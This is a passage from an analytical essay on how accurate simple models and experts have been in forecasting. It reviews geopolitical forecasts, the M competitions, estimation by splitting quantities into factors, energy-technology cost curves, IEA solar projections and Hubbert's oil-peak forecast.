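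The specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons, with an average squared error of 0.034 against 0.057 for the other forecasters. By the paper's counts, a rule that always predicted no change would have scored about 0.08. The specialists also beat a rule based on how often such events actually happened. On borders, both groups beat that second rule, but the specialists did no better than the other forecasters. Only 15 people counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. If Iran had also tested a bomb by 2022, the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons would have been larger.

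Specialist knowledge can even make forecasts worse. Hickman describes a former US diplomat, Marc Koehler, who finished in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament but did badly on China, the country he knew best, and much better on Africa, where he had never worked. This is only one man's record, and the nuclear forecasts suggest that expertise helps, so it is hard to generalize about its effect.

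### When complex methods began to win

Tetlock's results don't settle how elaborate an extrapolation rule should be. Since 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have studied this question through open contests called the M competitions. Entrants receive the early part of many real data series and forecast the rest, which the organisers hold back.

The first competition used 1,001 time series, mostly from business and economics. Statistically sophisticated methods did not generally forecast better than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the most weight to recent ones. In a second, much smaller round, forecasters could ask companies about the figures and use their own judgment, but they did not beat simple smoothing either. The third round, published in 2000, used 3,003 series, and complex methods again had no general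 advantage.

Complex methods won the later rounds. In the fourth, in 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, which was almost 10 per cent more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three smoothing methods. But the six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than the benchmark. In the fifth round, in 2020, entrants forecast about 42,000 series of sales at Walmart. The top entries used machine learning, mainly methods that combine many decision trees, and the winner beat the best benchmark by more than 20 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark.

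The amount of data probably explains much of this change. A method that learns from thousands of related series can estimate many parameters. Ten yearly measurements of a single trend are too few for that, so the results from 1982 are still the relevant ones for most rough models. The forecasts also covered short periods. Entrants in the fifth round forecast 28 days ahead, and even the forecasts for yearly series in the fourth round went only six years ahead, so none of the rounds tested whether a trend would last for thirty years.

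### Splitting an unknown quantity into factors

Many rough models multiply guesses, unlike tallies and smoothing formulas, which start from data. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether this is more accurate than guessing directly, using 280 people who answered a newspaper advertisement at the University of Oregon. Some guessed a quantity directly, while others guessed its factors, which the researchers combined with a formula to get the total.

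The table gives the average errors as ratios.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct guess | Product of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
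| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as about 20-fold, but 20 is the median *difference* between the two error ratios. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only three of the five gains (area, accidents and wheat) were statistically clear. The result for accidents also looks too good, because the reported spread of answers to that question implies an average error of at least 2.7.

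The two earlier experiments that they reanalysed show the same pattern. For six large and uncertain quantities in a 1988 study, splitting the estimate reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For three such quantities in a 1975 study, it reduced the error from a factor of 18 to 5.7. For five smaller quantities on which people roughly agreed, splitting raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The 1988 figures compare a whole group's average guess with the truth, so random errors had largely cancelled and the remaining error was mostly a shared bias.

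Splitting an estimate into factors did not always help, even when the quantity was large. It worked for wheat, where people agreed more closely about the factors than about the total. For Argentine immigrants, they were as uncertain about each factor as about the answer, and the product was nearly ten times worse than the direct guess. One of those factors was the population of the United States, which people typically misjudged by a factor of two. Anyone building a real model would look that number up, so splitting can probably help a careful forecaster more than it helped the people in the experiment.

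It may also overstate the benefit for specialists, who might have guessed the totals much better than newspaper readers. On large quantities, splitting mostly prevented enormous errors, but it did not make people precise. Across all ten questions, 9 per cent of the products came within a tenth of the true value, compared with 11 per cent of the direct guesses. People expected to be that close about a third of the time or more with either method.

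### Audits of old technology forecasts

Technology forecasts are closer in subject to energy and AI, but forecasters seldom wrote them to be scored, so an auditor has to find them, decide what each one claimed and judge whether it came true.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, named 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of experts to judge all 100, and they concluded that fewer than half had arrived in time. In computing and communications about 80 per cent had, while every other field scored below 50 per cent. Albright attributes the success in computing to trends that continued for decades. The audit mainly shows that a steady trend makes a field easier to predict. Because Kahn and Wiener used judgment rather than calculation,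 it doesn't show that a formula would have done better.

Other audits compared methods directly. Mullins (2012), in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting*, a report for the US Department of Defense, collected forecasts from published documents and checked whether and when the events had occurred. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, examined nine features of such forecasts in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as trend analysis, gave the most accurate dates, while expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best for predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Dates were too late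 about as often as they were too early.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of quantitative methods for technology, but nobody assigned the methods to questions at random. People extrapolate when they already have a measured trend and consult experts when they don't, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the questions rather than the methods. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, which is consistent with this.

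Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked experts to grade predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The experts rated overall accuracy quite high, with predictions about gathering and processing information scoring much better than those about physical effects. The contrast with Kahn and Wiener's record may be due as much to how the predictions were worded and graded as to forecasting skill, so percentages from different audits are not comparable. However, predictions about information technology were the most accurate in each audit that compared fields.

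### The forecasts people remember

Most forecasts are never checked. Gardner and Tetlock note that pundits make so many predictions that a few are bound to be right, while most are soon forgotten. If 200 people each published a rough model with a one-in-twenty chance of landing close to the truth, about ten of them would look impressive afterwards, even if none had any skill.

As evidence, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum has the same problem. Historians study it because the bomb worked, and few people would now read an equally careful argument for a weapon that turned out to be impossible. So the memorandum cannot show how often a wrong input leaves a decision unchanged. It also helped to bring about the bomb it predicted. Dawes gives a smaller example of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which a waiter expects a poor tip, serves the table carelessly and gets a poor tip.

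Dawes recommends that clinicians write down every prediction before the outcome, so that they cannot remember only the successes. Auditors of old forecasts can similarly include every forecast in a document or on a list, as Albright did. This still leaves out forecasts that nobody published.

Vague wording creates another bias. "Robots will be common in the home" could be true or false depending on what counts as a robot and how many count as common. An auditor must either decide what such statements meant or drop them and keep only the forecasts of people who were willing to be precise. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others. Tetlock and colleagues use a clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. They admit that some of their own questions failed,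 including one about becoming a "formally declared nuclear power".

The person who interprets a vague forecast usually knows what happened, which can bias the interpretation. Someone who owns a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may read the sentence about home robots more generously than a sceptic would. Gardner and Tetlock describe pundits who believe in hindsight that they saw events coming, and graders can make the same mistake. One remedy is for one person to turn each forecast into a precise claim before another looks up the outcome, though both may already know roughly what happened.

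### What carries over to one-off questions

Most of these tasks repeat, as when a parole board sees new parolees every year, and the forecasters could learn from the results. Gardner and Tetlock point out that weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals because they make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast the arrival of advanced AI have no such history of tested predictions, and even energy-cost elicitations and AI tournaments give forecasters only partial feedback.

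Without feedback, experts cannot correct their overconfidence, and modellers cannot fit their parameters to outcomes. Dawes's results suggest that the lack of feedback hurts modellers less, because they can give variables equal weights without any outcome data. He proposed such formulas for cases in which nobody can measure the result, such as a student's professional fulfilment twenty years later.

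However, Dawes scored his formulas by correlation, which mostly measures how well they rank cases. Doubling every student's predicted grade would leave a formula's correlation unchanged. Dawes defended this measure by arguing that most social choices are between alternatives, such as which students to admit. Similarly, a crude formula may be quite good at ranking ten research projects by promise, but that would be little evidence that it can estimate a cost or a date, where the number itself has to be accurate.

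The experiments on splitting an estimate into factors do test the effect of the number's size, and their subjects also had no feedback or training data. They support calculation for very large, unfamiliar quantities, provided that the factors are easier to estimate than the total. The computing power needed to train an AI system is such a quantity, since the figure has more than twenty digits and almost nobody has an intuition for it. Whether its factors are easier to estimate depends on which ones someone chooses. The case for splitting is weaker when the answer is a year or a probability, because neither is a huge number. Hickman multiplied factors to estimate the probability that Xi Jinping would stay in office, and other forecasters' estimates were closer.

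## Energy costs as forecast by trend rules and by experts

Forecasting the cost of a new energy technology is closer to answering a one-off question than predicting which prisoners will break parole is. The cost depends on inventions and policies with no close precedent, and governments have to decide on subsidies long before they know what it will be. But researchers can use the cost records of dozens of older technologies to test how well a simple rule would have predicted their costs. They have also surveyed specialists about some of the same costs, so they can compare the accuracy of the rules and the experts.

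### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = p₀ × e^(−μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the rate of decline. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed in 1936 that cost depends instead on how much manufacturers have made in total:

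cost at cumulative production x = p₀ × (x / x₀)^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), and analysts call the resulting percentage fall the learning rate. For a learning rate of 20 per cent, 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is about 0.32.

Suppose a device costs $100 when the world has made one gigawatt of it. Under Wright's law, with a 20% drop for each doubling of total production, it costs $80 after two gigawatts, $64 after four, and about $11 after 1,024, which is ten doublings. The first doubling takes one gigawatt of new production and the tenth takes 512, so costs fall fastest when a technology is rare.

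If cumulative production doubles every two years, the device gets 10.6 per cent cheaper each year under Wright's law, the same rate as under Moore's law. The two laws are equivalent whenever production grows exponentially, with μ equal to w times the growth rate of production. Their forecasts differ when that growth rate changes. If doubling began to take four years instead of two, the cost after ten years would be $57 under Wright's law but still $33 under Moore's law.

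The laws also have different implications for government policy. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a subsidy that raises production makes the technology cheaper. If costs fall only with time, the subsidy pays for expensive equipment that would have become cheap anyway.

### Back-tests on dozens of technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, fitting each rule only to data from before the forecast date. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that used annual production instead of cumulative production did worse on short-range forecasts. A version of Wright's law with a one-year lag did about as well as the original.

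The two rules with an extra variable did worse than the two simple laws at long range. One combined annual with cumulative production, and Nagy and colleagues attribute its long-range errors to the additional parameter. The other combined Moore's law with Wright's. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the statistical comparison. These results are another example of the trade-off between bias and variance, in records only 10 to 39 years long.

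Wright's law is probably less useful in practice than its narrow lead over Moore's law suggests. Unlike Moore's law, which uses only the date, Wright's law needs a figure for production. The back-test used the true figure for the target year, but a real forecaster would have to predict it, and official forecasts of solar deployment have often been far too low.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so running both does not provide two independent forecasts. In the 2013 test, errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Whether a technology's trend is steady therefore matters much more than which law a forecaster uses to extend it.

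Nagy and colleagues also published a forecast for household solar electricity, using Moore's law and data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the expected error, not confidence limits, and the error grows from a factor of two to a factor of about five over the ten years.

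Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, in which each year brings the average trend plus a random shock that never wears off. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years beyond the latest cost. The expected squared error, in natural logarithms, is

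K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same m changes. The term τ comes from future shocks, which pile up even if the forecaster knows the trend perfectly. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, and the fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data look back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend.

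For a technology with yearly shocks of about 10 per cent, the formula gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | Error with 10 yearly changes | Error with 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 1.8 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach with more than 6,000 back-tested forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. A version of the formula that allows good and bad years to cluster described the errors well. Clustering makes long-range errors larger than those in the table. Some trends broke, but not by enough or often enough to make the forecasts useless.

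A trend rule can give probabilities if its error is known. Using 2013 data, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 at about 5 per cent, whereas a single trend line would have implied that this was impossible.

They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. This makes costs harder to forecast for fast-improving technologies such as computing, but it matters less for forecasting dates. By their fitted relationship, a typical shock equals about one year's progress for a technology with μ = 0.1 and about ten months' progress for one with μ = 0.5. Forecasts of when each technology will reach a cost target should therefore be about equally uncertain if the targets are the same number of years away.

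The main weakness of these back-tests is the choice of technologies. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of data on cost and production, and a product that fails in the market seldom leaves such a record. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that the choice of data made little difference to their basic results. Even so, the remaining 53 technologies are strong evidence about how far an established cost decline can be trusted, but weaker evidence about whether a new technology's costs will fall.

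### The rules against expert elicitations

None of this shows whether experts would have done better. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected expert elicitations, structured interviews or surveys in which specialists give probability ranges for a quantity, that dated from 2007 to 2016. They also generated forecasts from data available in various past years, using four versions of Moore's or Wright's law, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

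Only six technologies had both expert cost forecasts and observed costs. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

Each method gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies.

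However, both methods' medians were higher than the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so costs fell faster than past data or expert opinion implied.

In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers say that their comparison does not prove that models are better in all or most cases. They point out that it covers few technologies and at most ten years, and that some of the experts' ranges did contain the outcome. If the two methods were equally good, the models would still have the closer median in at least five of six cases about one time in nine. Two of the six technologies are also wind turbines and two are electrolysers, so there are fewer than six independent tests.

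The result on coverage seems more likely to hold up, because other evidence supports it. In Meng and colleagues' 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The political experts Tetlock studied were also overconfident. A trend rule's range can be calculated from its past errors, while experts have to imagine how far off they might be.

Elaborate models had the same bias. Integrated assessment models are large computer models of energy, the economy and the climate that governments use to compare climate policies. Their users have to assume how fast each technology's cost will fall. According to a summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, projections made with these models between 2010 and 2020 showed solar costs falling by 2.6 per cent a year, but the actual fall was about 15 per cent. Over ten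 years, the first rate cuts the cost by 23 per cent and the second by 80 per cent. Some modellers had also set a minimum cost for solar, and actual prices repeatedly fell below it.

Way et al. (2022) replaced such assumptions with probabilistic forecasts based on cost data, and calculated the cost of the world's energy system in three scenarios. They found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. The back-tests support the method, but the projected savings depend on how quickly countries build the equipment, and most of the forecast period is still in the future. In the fast scenario, the 95 per cent range for the cost of solar power in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

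*Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025), which assembled figures from 114 studies, cites recent research finding that many projections are still too high, especially for solar power and batteries. Fear of ridicule may be one reason. Gambhir, a researcher interviewed by Quartz, said that experts risk ridicule if they predict that a cost will drop by 80 per cent in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Concern for reputation doesn't affect what a formula calculates, although the person who publishes the result still has a reputation to protect.

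### Two surveys of wind experts

Experts underestimated how far the cost of wind power would fall. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016), in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, reported a 2015 survey of 163 specialists. Each gave a median forecast and a low-cost forecast, which they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of being too high. By 2019 the cost of electricity from onshore wind had fallen by 28 to 36 per cent, depending on the estimate, and from offshore wind by 28 to 49 per cent. Both had fallen much further than the typical expert expected even in the low-cost case. In several earlier elicitations, experts had also underestimated falls in the cost of solar power.

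Wright's law would have been about as wrong as the experts on onshore wind. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* puts the learning rate over those five years at 35 to 46 per cent, two to four times the long-term rate that a forecaster would have extended. The rule would probably have done worse than the experts on offshore wind, because costs there had risen between 2000 and 2014 and an extrapolation would have shown them rising further. The experts correctly predicted that the trend would reverse and were wrong only about how fast costs would fall.

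The experts had been told to ignore interest rates and steel prices. Both fell, but this explains little of the error. The experts also underestimated how fast turbines would grow. They expected the average capacity of offshore turbines in Europe to rise from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030, but it had reached 7 by 2019. Competitive auctions for new wind farms may also have pushed costs down more than they expected.

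The more accurate experts had forecast lower costs and given wider ranges. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference to their accuracy. Among the offshore specialists, a small group that the researchers had picked in advance as leading experts was more accurate than the rest. But the survey looked ahead to 2050, so five years is a short test, and the gap could still close.

The team repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half those made in 2015, mostly because the starting point was lower. The experts expected roughly the same percentage fall as before, and their onshore forecasts implied a learning rate of about 13 per cent, close to the long-term average. Keeping to that rate was sensible if the rapid fall of the previous five years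 was luck, but it would make the forecasts too high again if the trend had changed. Five years of data cannot settle which is true, and anyone using a trend rule must also choose how much of the past to include.

### Where costs do not fall

Solar modules are the strongest example in favor of trend rules. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond contrast this decline with coal and nuclear power. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and the cost of American nuclear power roughly doubled or tripled while solar costs fell.

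For several decades, experts also underestimated nuclear costs in the United States, by a factor of about three. So energy experts are not always too pessimistic about new technology. Extending the actual trend in nuclear costs would at least have given the right direction. A forecast would have failed if it assumed that nuclear power must have a learning rate like solar's because both are new ways to generate electricity.

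*The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) notes that nuclear costs have risen with experience in much of the world, but that South Korea seems to have learned to build reactors more cheaply.

Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, compiled a record of all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years, with costs for 206 of them. They estimate that costs rose overall by 20 per cent with each doubling of capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 41 per cent. Costs fell by 18 per cent per doubling in the United States but rose by 53 per cent in New Zealand.

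Mueller and colleagues interviewed 51 specialists to find out why. Developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first, so later plants had to drill in worse places. The rock differs at every site, which makes it hard to repeat a design, and much of the skill belongs to local drilling crews. Wright's formula includes none of these factors, so a forecaster who knew only the total capacity built could not tell in advance that geothermal costs would behave differently from solar costs.

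### Technologies with little deployment

A trend rule also needs enough past data to establish a trend. Mueller and colleagues cite advice to use data covering at least three doublings of capacity, but the geothermal dataset that many earlier researchers used covers only 0.3 of a doubling. For an early-stage technology there may be no data at all, and experts are then often the only source of forecasts.

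Forecasters sometimes fill the gap with a learning rate from similar products. Atouife and Jenkins show that this leaves open another choice, which can matter more than the rate. They studied the stack, the part of an electrolyser where electricity splits water. The two main types on sale are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). Alkaline stacks have a long history in the chemical industry, and about 23 gigawatts had been installed by 2024. PEM stacks, which use scarce metals such as platinum and iridium, had reached about 1 gigawatt.

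Atouife and Jenkins assumed a learning rate of 20 per cent and asked what it would take to cut the cost of a PEM stack from $600 to $300 per kilowatt. At that rate, halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings of total production, which brings it to about 8.6 times its starting level. If both types share one learning curve, the starting level is about 24 gigawatts, and buying the roughly 180 more needed would cost about $60 billion. If the cost of PEM stacks falls only with their own production, the starting level is 1 gigawatt, and about $3 billion is enough.

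The gap widens for harder targets. Reaching $100 per kilowatt takes 287 gigawatts of new stacks with separate learning curves and 6,180 with a shared one. By 2024, companies had announced projects totalling 520 gigawatts, though only 20 gigawatts had final approval. At the same learning rate, the target can therefore look either demanding or out of reach, depending on whether the curves are separate or shared.

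The two spending figures are not quite comparable, because the $60 billion would buy stacks of both types and some of that money might be spent anyway. Separate curves can also give the more pessimistic forecast. If the world bought only alkaline stacks, a shared curve would predict cheaper PEM stacks, while separate curves would predict no change in their cost. Atouife and Jenkins think some, but not all, knowledge passes between the two types, so the truth would lie somewhere between the two models. Splitting the curve again, between Chinese and Western factories, raises the total amount the world must build for every region to reach a given cost.

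Varying the learning rate between 15 and 25 per cent, as a careful modeller would, does not reveal this problem, because the range of results from one model structure leaves out the result from another. The same was true of Hickman's two models of AI risk. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several structures and checking whether a policy makes sense under each. This lets a government see which assumption its plan depends on, though it doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

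### Using experts to choose the learning rate

The failures suggest relying on experts to explain why a technology is hard to standardise, which they can often do, and using data to measure how fast costs fell for comparable technologies. Mueller and colleagues applied a recently developed method of this kind to geothermal power.

Experts first rate a technology, or each of its main parts, on design complexity and the need for customisation. Design complexity is how many components and people have to work together, and the need for customisation is how much the design must change for each site or user. Solar modules score low on both, and nuclear plants are highly complex. The forecaster then looks up the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings and puts that range into Wright's law. The experts never have to guess a future cost. They identify the features that matter, which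 Dawes thought people do well, and leave the combining to a formula.

Checking such a method against the past costs of existing technologies is a weaker test than forecasting future costs, because an expert who rates nuclear plants as complex already knows how their costs changed. The forecaster must also decide which technologies share a learning curve.

A harder test is under way in geothermal power. Two new designs are meant to work without natural hot water underground. Enhanced systems fracture the rock to let water through, and closed-loop systems circulate a fluid through sealed wells. In 2024 the International Energy Agency used expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by up to 80 per cent by 2035. Mueller and colleagues conclude from their ratings and interviews that the new designs may learn faster than older plants in suitable places, but that costs are unlikely to fall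 rapidly worldwide as solar's did. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, an 80 per cent fall takes just over seven doublings, or about 150 times the initial capacity. That much growth is implausible for geothermal power as a whole, which added only 0.2 gigawatts in 2024, but less so for a new design that starts from almost nothing and has its own learning curve.

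## Forecasts of energy use, oil output and warming checked against outcomes

Simple models have a more mixed record in forecasting quantities, such as electricity demand, than in forecasting costs. Errors in demand forecasts can be expensive because power stations take years to build. In 1983 a public utility in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion in bonds, partly because it had misjudged future electricity demand. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) calls this the largest public bond failure in US history.

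### US energy use in 2000

Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s often chose 2000 as their target year. In *What Can History Teach Us*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Almost all of the dozens of forecasts that the US Department of Energy had collected were too high.

| Forecast | Method | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
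|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends by sector, with judgment | 141 | 1.4 times too high |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | Trend extrapolation | 201 | 2.0 times too high |
| Dupree, revised 1975 | The same, adjusted for higher prices | 172 | 1.7 times too high |
| Lovins, 1976 | Scenario based on engineering estimates | about 103 | almost none |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Econometric model | 168 | 1.6 times too high |

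Dupree and West's figure was the last official forecast before the oil embargo of 1973. They assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. Their figures imply that the country was then using about 75 exajoules, so a forecast of no growth would have been more accurate. Energy use had risen in step with economic output for decades, but the embargo broke that pattern as Americans found ways to use energy more efficiently.

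Hudson and Jorgenson's more elaborate model, which used past data to estimate how energy use responds to prices and other economic variables, did little better. The oil and electricity prices they assumed for 2000 were about right, so the error came mainly from the model. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this type produce the correct figure for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. They also cite a review of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which econometric methods were no more accurate than trend extrapolation and judgment.

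The 1963 forecast of energy use by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors cancelled. Use grew faster than expected before the embargo and more slowly afterwards. The method would have seemed excellent in 1980, but its figure for 2000 was 37 per cent too high.

The physicist Amory Lovins was partly lucky too. He wanted to show that a future with low energy use was possible, not that it was likely. His curve for energy use was falling by 2000, but actual use rose from 87 to 103 exajoules during the 1990s. He also expected no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country had. Still, he asked how much energy people needed for each purpose, which almost no trend forecaster did. In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his analysis an E, the lowest grade,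 while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. The specialists' opinions of a model seem to have depended heavily on whether they liked its conclusion.

Asking what people use energy for can also show when demand is nearing a limit. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, and the state's energy commission correctly inferred that electricity use would grow more slowly. Chauncey Starr, by contrast, extended a trend in the share of US energy used to generate electricity and forecast 50 per cent for 2000. The actual share was 33 per cent.

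### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2000, according to Energy Bulletin, it expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. By about 2010, the world was installing roughly that much in a single year.

The agency's later outlooks repeated the error. Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each one started from the latest, higher figure for annual installations and assumed that installations would stay near that level. The main scenario in the 2018 outlook even had them falling to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

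A plain exponential would have been much more accurate than the IEA's 2018 scenario. Annual solar installations rose from about 18 gigawatts in 2010 to about 100 in 2018, or 24 per cent a year. Continuing at that rate gives 450 gigawatts for 2025, while a steady decline towards the IEA's figure gives about 96. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts for that year. That is about 1.3 times the exponential's figure and about six times the 2018 scenario's.

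According to a critic's summary in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the IEA defends itself by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario was a conditional projection of what would follow from policies that governments had adopted or announced. That excuses some of the error, since governments later did more. But the errors were nearly always in the same direction, and a reader who wanted to know what was likely to happen would have had to correct for them.

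The agency's projections of total energy demand were much better. A study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found them largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly, and solar supplied so little energy for most of that period that a sixfold error in the solar forecast hardly affected the total.

The exponential cannot stay accurate for long either. If installations kept growing by 24 per cent a year, they would reach about 5,100 gigawatts in 2035. The panels installed in that year alone would generate almost a third as much electricity as the world used in 2025, assuming the output per gigawatt in one of the IEA's scenarios. The agency's 2025 outlook has installations averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, again close to the current level, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The outlook could be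 right this time. In 2025 the agency cut its forecast for the rest of the decade because of lower solar additions, after years of raising it.

### Hubbert's curve

A fixed supply sets a more definite limit. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used this limit to forecast when US oil production would peak. He reasoned that production must start and end at zero, and that the area under the production curve must equal all the oil the country would ever produce. A third of that oil was already gone and output was still rising, so there were few ways to draw the rest of the curve.

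Hubbert drew his curves by hand, but later writers usually describe them with the logistic equation:

P = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

Here P is yearly production, Q is all the oil produced so far, U is the total that will ever be produced, and k is the growth rate at the start. While Q is small, production grows exponentially. It peaks when half the oil is gone, and the time left until then is

T = ln((U − Q)/Q) / k

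By the start of 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, including 2.42 billion in 1955. Hubbert put U at 150 billion barrels, based largely on other geologists' estimates, and then tried 200 billion in case that was too low. For each value of U, the 1955 figures determine k and therefore the date of the peak:

| U (billion barrels) | k | Peak from the logistic equation | Hubbert's own date |
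|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.071 | late 1964 | about 1965 |
| 200 | 0.063 | mid-1972 | about 1970 |
| 590 | 0.051 | about 2002 | – |

The last row uses an estimate of 590 billion by Zapp of the US Geological Survey. In 1962 Vincent McKelvey, also of the Survey, called that estimate conservative. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists several official estimates from the 1960s, all at least twice Hubbert's higher figure.

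Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* dates the peak in US production to November 1970. Output that year was 3.5 billion barrels, while Hubbert's higher curve peaked at 3 billion. He did far better than the government's specialists, though he was a specialist himself and they disagreed mainly about how much oil could ultimately be recovered. His success came from his second estimate, which added 50 billion barrels to his original 150 billion. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* describes that addition as arbitrary. Using the original estimate, he expected the peak nine years after his forecast, but it took almost fifteen.

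Production then declined, with one interruption, until 2008. After that, companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 US output passed its 1970 record. Hubbert had counted only oil that the methods of 1956 could extract, about a third of what was underground. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak, not to reverse it. A more careful survey of 1956 reserves would not have prevented the error, because later technology made more oil recoverable.

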